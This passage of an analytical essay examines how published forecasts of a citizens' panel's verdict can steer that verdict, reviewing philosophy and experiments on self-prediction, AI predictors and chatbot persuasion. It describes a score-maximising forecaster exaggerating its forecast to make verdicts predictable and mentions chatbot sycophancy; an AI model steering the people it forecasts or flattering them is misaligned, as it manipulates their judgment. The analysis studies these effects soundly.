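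Deferring to the forecast also makes a panel's verdict less useful to outsiders. Endorsement by a panel that saw no forecast would raise an outsider's credence in the claim about waiting times from one half to two thirds, because such a panel endorses the claim twice as often when it is true as when it is false. If a panel endorses with probability 0.9 whether the claim is true or false, its endorsement should leave the outsider's credence at one half.

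### Discounting an exaggerated forecast

Panel members who know that the forecaster is paid more when verdicts are predictable can correct for its motive. At a slope of 0.3, the forecaster reports 0.675 when the accurate number is 0.6. It exaggerates the distance from one half in the same proportion for any other panel with this slope, as long as the report stays at or below 1. Members could therefore multiply the report's distance from one half by 4/7 to recover the accurate number.

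However, the correction changes the response function. Suppose the panel moves 0.3 of the way from its original probability towards what it thinks the forecast means. If members shrink the published number before responding to it, they move only about 0.17 points for each point of the published forecast. The forecaster then gains less by exaggerating, so the forecaster's best report is lower.

| How members read the forecast | Multiplier on the distance from one half | Forecaster's best report | What members take it to mean | Endorsement |
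|---|---|---|---|---|
| At face value | 1 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.623 |
| Corrected for the old exaggeration | 0.57 | 0.607 | 0.561 | 0.588 |
| Corrected for the exaggeration that remains | 0.77 | 0.630 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

In the middle row, the members discount the forecast too much. If they then discount less, the forecaster exaggerates more, and each further correction overshoots by a little less than the one before. The corrections converge on the last row, where members multiply the forecast's distance from 0.5 by 1/1.3 and correctly read 0.63 as 0.6.

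If readers move a fraction a of the way toward the forecast, the correct discount is to multiply the report's distance from 0.5 by 1/(1 + a). The forecaster then reports 0.5 + 0.1(1 + a). At a = 0.6, that report is 0.66, and readers who discount it correctly would endorse with probability 0.6. If they instead took the forecast at face value, the forecaster would report 1 and they would endorse with probability 0.84.

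This would be hard for a citizens' panel to do. The members must know the scoring rule, know how strongly they respond as a group, and all discount by the same amount. The forecaster must also know that they will discount this way. A newspaper reader who takes the 0.63 at face value gets a wrong number. Shrinking also doesn't help when the number has no evidence behind it, as with the accurate 0.9 above. Members judging the proposal should ignore such a number.

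### Telling people what they will choose

The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay argued in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960) that a prediction of your choice need not bind you once you have heard it. His *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* gives a short version about breakfast. An observer who knows everything about your brain predicts whether you will choose porridge or prunes. The prediction may be infallible as long as the observer says nothing. But hearing it changes the brain state that the observer studied, so the prediction is then "merely an invitation to choose how to act". An observer who tries to allow for the effect of telling you must also allow for the effect of that allowance, and so on without end. A sneeze in its final stage is different, because hearing about it gives you no power to stop it.

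Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, replies that the observer can look for a prediction that already includes its own effect, instead of correcting one prediction after another. Fink offers this as a fallible intuition, but the fixed-point argument of 1954 confirms it for probability forecasts, as long as the response to the forecast is continuous. MacKay is still right about someone determined to do the opposite of whatever the observer predicts, though many people would eat the porridge whether or not anyone had predicted it.

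MacKay also asks whether a prediction has an unconditional claim on the person's assent, meaning that she would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it. In the running example, the forecast of 0.6 has such a claim if disregarding a forecast has the same effect as never seeing it, because the panel then endorses with probability 0.6 whether or not it accepts the number. For the panel with three accurate forecasts, 0.9 has no such claim. It is accurate if the members accept it, but if they disregard it, the probability of endorsement is 0.6 and they were right to disregard it. MacKay's test therefore distinguishes the two forecasts, even though both are accurate for a panel that accepts them.

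### Several predictions, each true if believed

*Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?*, a forum post, gives the example of the belief "I will go to the beach this evening", whose truth depends on what the believer does. In "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), the philosopher David Velleman argued that people deciding what to do are often in this position. Someone may be able to conclude that she will go to the beach or that she will stay at home, and whichever she concludes will come true because she concluded it. She would be right either way, so the evidence doesn't oblige her to adopt one conclusion over the other. Ordinarily we should believe only what the evidence supports because otherwise we are likely to be wrong, but that reason doesn't apply to her. Her freedom to adopt either conclusion is compatible with determinism, since an observer might know all along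 which she would adopt.

The panel with three accurate forecasts has a similar freedom. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are each consistent with everything known about the panel, because each would be accurate if the members adopted it. In Velleman's cases, the person who has the freedom also uses it, but a forecaster that publishes 0.9 chooses for the panel. Members who defer to that forecast mistake an open choice for a fact the forecaster has discovered.

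This freedom covers only the verdict, so it doesn't license wishful thinking about the hospitals themselves. The members can make endorsement likely by expecting it, but they can't shorten hospital waiting times by expecting them to fall. The evidence about hospitals therefore constrains their judgment of the proposal as much as before. The freedom belongs to the panel as a whole, because a single member's expectation hardly changes the vote. If everyone else has accepted the forecast of 0.9, she should expect endorsement too, though she can still vote against the proposal.

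Hilary Greaves's "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013) considers cases where a person's own credence affects the truth. In one, Alice's boss dislikes confidence, so if her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Only a credence of one half matches her chance. In another, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence matches his chance, as it would for a panel with a slope of 1. Credences of 0 and 1 have the best expected Brier score, and they score equally well, so the score gives Bob no reason to prefer clearing the chasm to falling into it.

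In Greaves's hardest case, Emily could improve her expected accuracy by adopting a plainly false belief. She can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the others has a 1/2 chance of coming out, and giving each a credence of 1/2 brings an expected Brier penalty of 2.5 points in total. If she could convince herself that the first child is absent, the others would be certain to come out. By predicting this, she would reduce her total penalty to 1 point, all of it for the child she can see. Greaves finds that a version of causal decision theory, which judges a choice by what it would bring about, gives sensible answers in most of the puzzles. For cases like Emily's, no theory that chooses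 credences by their expected accuracy seems to match our intuitive judgment.

A panel could make Emily's mistake by abandoning a sound view of the evidence in favor of a verdict that everyone could predict. Its members would then have accurate expectations of one another, but their task was to judge a proposal.

### Accuracy and the source of an endorsement

If a forecaster has a good record of predicting the conclusions of panels that never saw its forecasts, people who are deliberating have a reason to give its next forecast some weight, at least if those panels reasoned well. The same record with panels that read the forecasts is a much weaker reason, because the forecaster could have achieved it by steering the panels toward its predictions.

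Withholding the forecast from some panels would show whether it influences verdicts, but that influence can be legitimate. Suppose panels that read the forecast endorse 75% of the time and panels that don't read it endorse 60% of the time. The difference might come from the forecaster's evidence, or from a wish to be on the winning side. To separate these explanations, the organisers could give further panels the forecaster's evidence without the number. If those panels also endorsed 75% of the time, the number probably had roughly the same effect as the evidence would have had. If they endorsed only 60% of the time, the number itself changed the verdicts.

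Members can also ask themselves whether they would still endorse the proposal if they knew how the forecaster had chosen its number. Someone who endorsed it partly because of an accurate forecast of 0.9 loses that reason on learning that 0.1 would have been just as accurate, but this doesn't weaken other reasons for endorsing it, such as a study of waiting times.

An inaccurate forecast can even leave the verdict unchanged. The members who knew how to discount the forecast of 0.63 endorsed with probability 0.6, as they would have without it. The panel that read 0.9 was given an accurate forecast, and it endorsed with probability 0.9 instead of the 0.6 it would have had without one.

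## What people do when shown forecasts of their own decisions

The slopes used so far, such as 0.3 and 0.6, were assumptions. The difference matters because a score-maximising forecaster overstates slightly at 0.3 but reports certainty at 0.6. To measure a slope, researchers would have to randomly assign people different forecasts of the same decision and compare what they decide. Experiments on self-prediction and algorithmic predictions do part of this. They show that predictions can change what people do, but it is hard to estimate a slope from their results.

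### Predicting one's own behaviour

Asking people to predict their own behaviour can change it. Steven Sherman showed this in 1980 with a request to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Of the people who received the request without warning, 4% agreed. Sherman asked another group to predict their answer first. In that group, 48% predicted they would agree, and 31% did when the request came. Sherman called these prediction errors "self-erasing" because people overestimated how helpful they would be and then became more helpful.

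In *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999) reanalysed the data from Sherman's three experiments and the later ones they could find. The last column of the table shows the change in behaviour divided by the difference between the control group's behaviour and the prediction.

| Action | People | Did it without predicting | Predicted they would | Did it after predicting | Share of the distance covered |
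|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against their own opinion | 36 | 67% | 29% | 33% | 89% |
| Sing the national anthem over the phone | 52 | 68% | 44% | 42% | 108% |
| Collect money for charity | 91 | 4% | 48% | 31% | 61% |
| Register to vote | 46 | 9% | 71% | 21% | 19% |
| Vote in the 1984 presidential election | 56 | 62% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Vote in a close 1986 Senate race | 1,139 | 87% | 100% | 86% | −8% |
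| Vote in a minor 1987 primary | 346 | 35% | 83% | 44% | 19% |
| Pledge a donation to their old college | 390 | 46% | 53% | 46% | 0% |
| Use their health club soon afterwards | 142 | 7% | 61% | 14% | 13% |
| Refrain from cheating on a quiz | 81 | 29% | 59% | 51% | 73% |

The experimenters varied only whether people made a prediction, and people chose their own answers. The question may have reminded them of a duty, and it might have had the same effect whatever they answered. The last column would be the slope only if a person's own prediction worked like a published forecast.

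The size of the studies is another reason for caution. Weighted by number of participants, the average shift was 62% of the distance in the six studies with fewer than a hundred people and 7% in the four larger ones. This could be because small studies with uninteresting results tended to go unpublished, or because of the behaviors the larger studies covered. Turnout in the Senate race was already so high that a prediction had little room to raise it, and without that race the average for the larger studies was 15%.

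Spangenberg and Greenwald conclude that the effect appears mainly when the action is socially desirable and people can't predict it confidently from experience. In the 1987 primary, it was statistically significant only among people with a middling voting record. The college alumni had received donation requests before and knew how they usually responded. The researchers who ran the alumni study also suspected reactance, the urge to resist an attempt at influence, because the caller asking for the prediction represented the college that wanted the money. An organiser known to favour a proposal might meet the same resistance when publishing a forecast of its success.

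Larger reviews find a smaller effect than Sherman did. *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question–behavior effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) combined 104 studies and found an average correlation of 0.137 between being questioned about an action and doing it. For an action that about half of people perform, this means that 57% of those questioned do it, compared with 43% of those not questioned. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) estimated an effect of about 12 percentage points on the same scale, from 116 tests. *Can answering questions change health behaviours?* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues) found an effect of about 7 points across 96 studies, but the estimate depended on the studies' risk of bias.

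Results varied widely around the average, and Spangenberg and colleagues attribute 92% of this variation to real differences between the studies. Asking people to predict their behaviour had a larger effect (0.183) than asking about their intentions (0.115), and unfamiliar actions changed more than familiar ones. Asking face to face seemed to reduce the behaviour, although three of the five studies behind that result came from one article.

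Most members of a citizens' panel have never voted on the proposal before them, so they resemble the people whom these questions influenced most. But neither endorsing nor rejecting a hospital plan is clearly the socially desirable answer, so asking members to predict their votes may not push them consistently in one direction. Even so, asking on the first morning could shift the result by a few points before anyone publishes a forecast.

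### Knowing that a prediction exists

People may also change their behaviour because someone else has predicted it, even if they don't know what the prediction is. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing after someone has predicted your choice. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held one dollar, and Box B held either three dollars or nothing. The experimenters told them that an AI system had already predicted their choice and had put the three dollars in Box B only if it predicted they would take Box B alone.

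Taking both boxes earns a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contains. In the first study, 41 of 100 participants still took only Box B when a prediction determined its contents, compared with 26 of 100 in a control group where a random wheel did. The second study had 601 participants and found a larger difference. About 15% took only Box B when a random process filled it, compared with 45% when the experimenters mentioned an AI prediction. Some participants first had an eight-exchange conversation with a chatbot, which asked them about luck and regret and then claimed to know what they would do. The conversation made no significant difference, and 42% of these participants took only Box B.

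No AI actually predicted anything in these experiments. A participant who leaves the dollar behind loses one dollar out of four if the supposed predictor always fills Box B, and their only dollar if it always leaves the box empty. Averaged over all participants, the loss is between 10.7% and 42.9% of what they could have earned.

Someone might take only Box B because they see their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the prediction is right with probability r, they would value Box B alone at 3r dollars and both boxes at 1 + 3(1 − r) dollars, so taking only Box B is better only if r is above two thirds. Participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at 62% or 63% on average, slightly below this threshold. Those who gave up the dollar were no more confident in the AI than those who kept it, so confidence doesn't explain the difference between them. Naito and Shirado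 suggest that people also differ in how closely they tie their actual choice to the choice they expected to make.

Some participants instead tried to outwit the AI. They expected it to predict a cautious choice, so they made the less cautious one and took only Box B.

Human predictors had at least as much influence as AI. In a third study, 303 people read about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and a freelance task, each with the same structure as the boxes. They gave up the sure benefit in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a prediction by human experts. The choices were hypothetical, and the stories also differed in their organisations and rewards, but the results don't support the idea that people defer to a forecast simply because it comes from a machine.

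Participants learned the predictions only in the fourth study, where 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half, it always predicted that they would take both boxes. The two groups behaved almost identically in the first round. By the fifth, 30.6% of those predicted to take both boxes took only Box B, while the reported accuracy figures imply that about 49% of the other group did.

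If we treat the two predictions as forecasts of 1 and 0, the difference gives a slope of about 0.18. It would be a mistake to use this number for a panel, because the participants may have been responding to the payoffs, and panel members aren't paid for confirming a forecast of their verdict. A prediction of "both boxes" left Box B empty, so anyone who took only that box went home with nothing and had an obvious reason to change their choice.

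The other three studies can't provide a slope either, because participants didn't know the prediction when they chose. They are relevant to a different assumption in the running example, that a panel would endorse with probability 0.6 whether it saw a forecast of 0.6 or none. If knowing that a prediction exists can change people's choices, a panel that knows about a sealed forecast may not behave like one that has never heard of it. Organisers who withhold some forecasts to measure an uninfluenced verdict would then also have to hide that those forecasts exist.

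### Reading a prediction about oneself

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, told people what an algorithm had predicted about them. They recruited 566 participants online for an investment game. An investor has 10 units of money and can keep them or hand them to a borrower. If the investor hands them over, the 10 units become 30, and the borrower may return any amount, including nothing. All the participants played the borrower, and each unit was worth ten cents.

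An algorithm used borrowers' answers to a questionnaire to predict whether they would return more than 10 units, which would leave the investor better off. Borrowers in the main condition stated how much they would return under each possible prediction before learning which one the algorithm had made about them.

| What borrowers knew | Returned after "more than 10" | Returned after "10 or less" |
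|---|---|---|
| The prediction, and that the investor had seen it | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| The prediction, and that the investor had not seen it | 13.22 | 10.45 |

Borrowers who received no prediction returned 12.15 units on average. The amounts moved towards the prediction in every case, and the shift was larger when the prediction was unfavourable.

Bauer and Gill give two reasons. The first is anchoring, the tendency to base a judgement on a reference point one has just seen. Borrowers' guesses about what investors expected moved with the prediction, even when the borrowers knew that the investor had never seen it. The second is a convenient excuse. If the investor saw an unfavourable prediction and invested anyway, the borrower could take this as a sign of trust or as a sign that the investor expected little. Borrowers tended towards the second interpretation, guessing that such an investor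 expected 5.79 units back, compared with 12.56 when there was no prediction. Unfavourable predictions that the investor had seen and invested despite were no longer self-fulfilling when they came from human experts instead of an algorithm.

Wrong predictions had the most influence, and correct ones made no significant difference. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to identify people who usually return favours. These people returned 13.73 units without a prediction, but only 9.49 after an algorithm classed them as unlikely to repay the investor. The others returned 9.41 units without a prediction and 12.46 after the algorithm classed them as likely to repay. As a result, the algorithm's accuracy was 19.4% higher when borrowers and investors saw its predictions, although the algorithm hadn't improved.

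The average amount returned differed by 4.32 units between the two predictions, or 14% of the 30 that a borrower could return. The difference was 9% when the investor hadn't seen the prediction. These differences are in money, but a slope measures a change in probability. To calculate one, we would need the share of borrowers who returned more than 10 units after each prediction, which we can't work out from an average such as 13.45. The prediction was also just "more" or "less", so a borrower couldn't distinguish a near-certain forecast from a marginal one. Borrowers also answered for both predictions side by side, which may have enlarged the difference by suggesting that their answers ought to differ.

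A vote on public policy is less open to this kind of excuse, because no investor is waiting for a return. But panel members may well care what others expect of them. Someone who reads that endorsement is 90% likely might conclude that the organisers want it, or that a no vote will disappoint the other members. Bauer and Gill also found that the effect on borrowers' beliefs was stronger among people with low self-esteem, so a forecast could change some panel members' views much more than others'.

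### Forecasts that come with arguments

A panel might receive a forecast from a chatbot that also explains it. *DeliberationBench* gives an idea of how far such a conversation can shift opinions on policy. In that experiment, 4,088 Americans were each assigned one of twelve topics and talked with one of six language models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their topic, and the rest, the control group, discussed travel. All participants rated policy proposals on their assigned topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The 65 proposals came from four deliberative polls, so the researchers could compare the chatbots' effect with that of deliberation.

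The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said they had changed their views. Individual ratings of the political proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points in either direction. Some of this is the normal variation in people's answers when they rate the same thing twice. But the average ratings also tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, and there was no sign of this in the control group. The models were not instructed to persuade anyone, and their effect was modest compared with earlier studies in which models were told to persuade.

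The deliberative polls on political topics had reduced the spread of opinions, whereas the spread grew slightly after the conversations with chatbots, although not significantly more than in the control group. In a later essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt mention sycophancy as a possible cause, because the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. They also point out that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and that another sample of citizens might have reached different conclusions in the original polls.

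No participant saw a forecast, so this experiment provides no direct evidence about the slope. It suggests how a forecast with reasons might affect a panel. If the chatbot gives members the same arguments they will hear over the following days, it only persuades them earlier, and the final vote may change little. The forecast has a lasting effect if members keep the number in mind after the arguments are familiar, or if the early shift changes who speaks up in the discussion. An experiment that measures opinions ten minutes later can't distinguish these possibilities.

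### From one member to the whole panel

All these experiments measured individuals, but the slope of the response function describes the panel, which can respond very differently. When a panel decides by majority and opinion is almost evenly divided, a small change in each member's probability of voting to endorse causes a much larger change in the probability that the panel endorses.

Suppose that each member becomes 3 percentage points more likely to vote yes after reading a forecast of 0.9 instead of 0.6. The slope for a member is then 0.1. The forecaster doesn't know exactly what share of the panel will vote yes, so let σ be the standard deviation of its uncertainty about that share. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve and the panel currently endorses with probability 0.6, then

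panel's slope ≈ 0.386/σ × member's slope

The number 0.386 is the height of the standard normal curve at the point that leaves 60% of its area on one side. The table applies the formula to a member's slope of 0.1. Its second column shows how many independent voters would produce the same uncertainty by chance alone.

| Forecaster's uncertainty about the share, σ | Equivalent number of independent voters | Panel's slope at 0.6 | Endorsement after a forecast of 0.9 |
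|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 25 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.03 | 278 | 1.29 | 0.89 |

In the last row, the forecast of 0.9 is almost self-fulfilling, although it changed only three votes in a hundred. That panel has three accurate forecasts, at about 0.06, 0.60 and 0.89, close to the 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 of the earlier example. So a deliberation in which each member reacts only weakly can produce a response that seemed more natural in a bank run.

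The better the forecaster knows the panel, the smaller σ is and the steeper the response becomes. In existing simulations, σ is far larger than in the last row. Estimates of initial support from the six models that simulated South Korea's reactor panel spanned 60 percentage points. With that much uncertainty, a three-point shift hardly changes the odds. The multiplier is also smaller when one side has a safe majority, and a panel that must reach consensus would need a different calculation.

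Three points is a small effect compared with those in the experiments above, but not for a deliberation. The members of the South Korean panel who took a side moved by only 2.2 points between their first survey and the end of the process. So even if a study found that forecasts barely influence individuals, forecasts could still have a large influence on verdicts.

### Polls and interest-rate committees

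Opinion polls and financial markets regularly produce forecasts of collective decisions, and the people who make those decisions read them. For example, the committee that sets a country's interest rate can see from market prices how likely traders think it is to cut the rate at its next meeting. Checking how often the decision follows the forecast would be a convenient way to estimate a slope from such records.

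Comparing a committee's decisions with a market's forecasts can't show whether the committee follows the market. The decisions match the forecasts equally well whether the committee follows the market (a slope of 1) or ignores it while the traders understand the committee well (a slope of 0). A calibration record can't reveal steering for the same reason.

To separate the two, an analyst would need a change in the forecast that had nothing to do with the economy, such as a price movement caused by one large investor forced to sell quickly. If the committee then became more likely to do what the distorted price implied, it would be following the market. Even a steep slope found this way might not apply to citizens, because the committee has a practical reason to do what traders expect. Surprising the market may cause a sharp fall in prices, while a citizens' panel does no such damage by surprising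 a forecaster.

In elections, Simon's bandwagon and underdog effects may also cancel out. If equal numbers of voters respond each way, the average slope is zero even though many people have changed what they do. The same could happen on a panel, but its average response would become steep if the organisers happened to recruit more of one kind of member.

### A direct test

Measuring directly how a forecast affects a panel's verdict requires panels that deliberate on the same proposal after being randomly assigned different forecasts of their own verdict. The organisers could obtain genuine forecasts that differ by asking several language models or human experts to forecast the verdict independently, then choosing a proposal on which they disagree widely. Each panel would read one of these forecasts with a truthful description of its source.

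Suppose the forecasts are 0.3 and 0.9, and the panel's response follows the straight line from the running example. The number of panels needed depends strongly on that line's slope.

| True slope | Endorsement after 0.3 | Endorsement after 0.9 | Panels per forecast for a difference of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 530 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 57 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 13 |

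These numbers would have to be about twice as large to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run just over 150 deliberative polls, according to *DeliberationBench*. Full-sized panels could therefore reveal a steep slope but not a shallow one.

Using small groups would be cheaper. Participants in a deliberative poll already discuss the proposals in randomly assigned groups, so organisers could give each group its own forecast and ask the group for a verdict. The largest poll in *DeliberationBench* had 962 participants, enough for 80 groups of twelve. Participants would have to keep their group's forecast private during the joint sessions with experts, or the comparison between groups would not be valid.

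Counting individual votes uses more of the information. If the slope for a member is 0.1, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 produce a difference of six percentage points, and about 560 people per forecast would be enough if they voted independently. But people who have discussed a proposal together don't vote independently, and with groups of twelve and a correlation of 0.1 between members' votes, the number rises to about 1,170 per forecast. Both forecasts together would then need roughly as many people as took part in all four polls behind *DeliberationBench*. Adjusting for each person's opinion before the forecast could cut that number by about half if first and final opinions are closely related.

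The organisers should ask for members' opinions before the forecast, just after it, and after the discussion. The second survey would show how members react on their own. The third would show whether discussion weakens or strengthens the effect, which the experiments on individuals cannot show. It would also help to ask members how they expect the others to vote and what they think the organisers hope for, because Bauer and Gill's borrowers changed their behaviour along with their beliefs about what was expected of them.

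Naito and Shirado's results raise a question that two more groups of panels would answer. One group would know that a sealed forecast exists, and the other would hear nothing about forecasts. If the two groups endorse at different rates, the existence of a forecast has an effect separate from its number. Testing a third number near the middle, such as 0.6, would also be valuable, because two forecasts give only the average slope between them. A response function that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle could have the same average slope as a straight line.

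Participants would also need a real decision to make. People who know their vote is only an exercise may follow a forecast to save effort, or ignore it because nothing depends on the answer. But an organiser could hardly justify showing a randomly chosen forecast to a panel with legal authority. Advisory panels are a reasonable compromise, especially if a council has promised to reply to their recommendations and receives the verdicts of all the groups, including those that saw no forecast.
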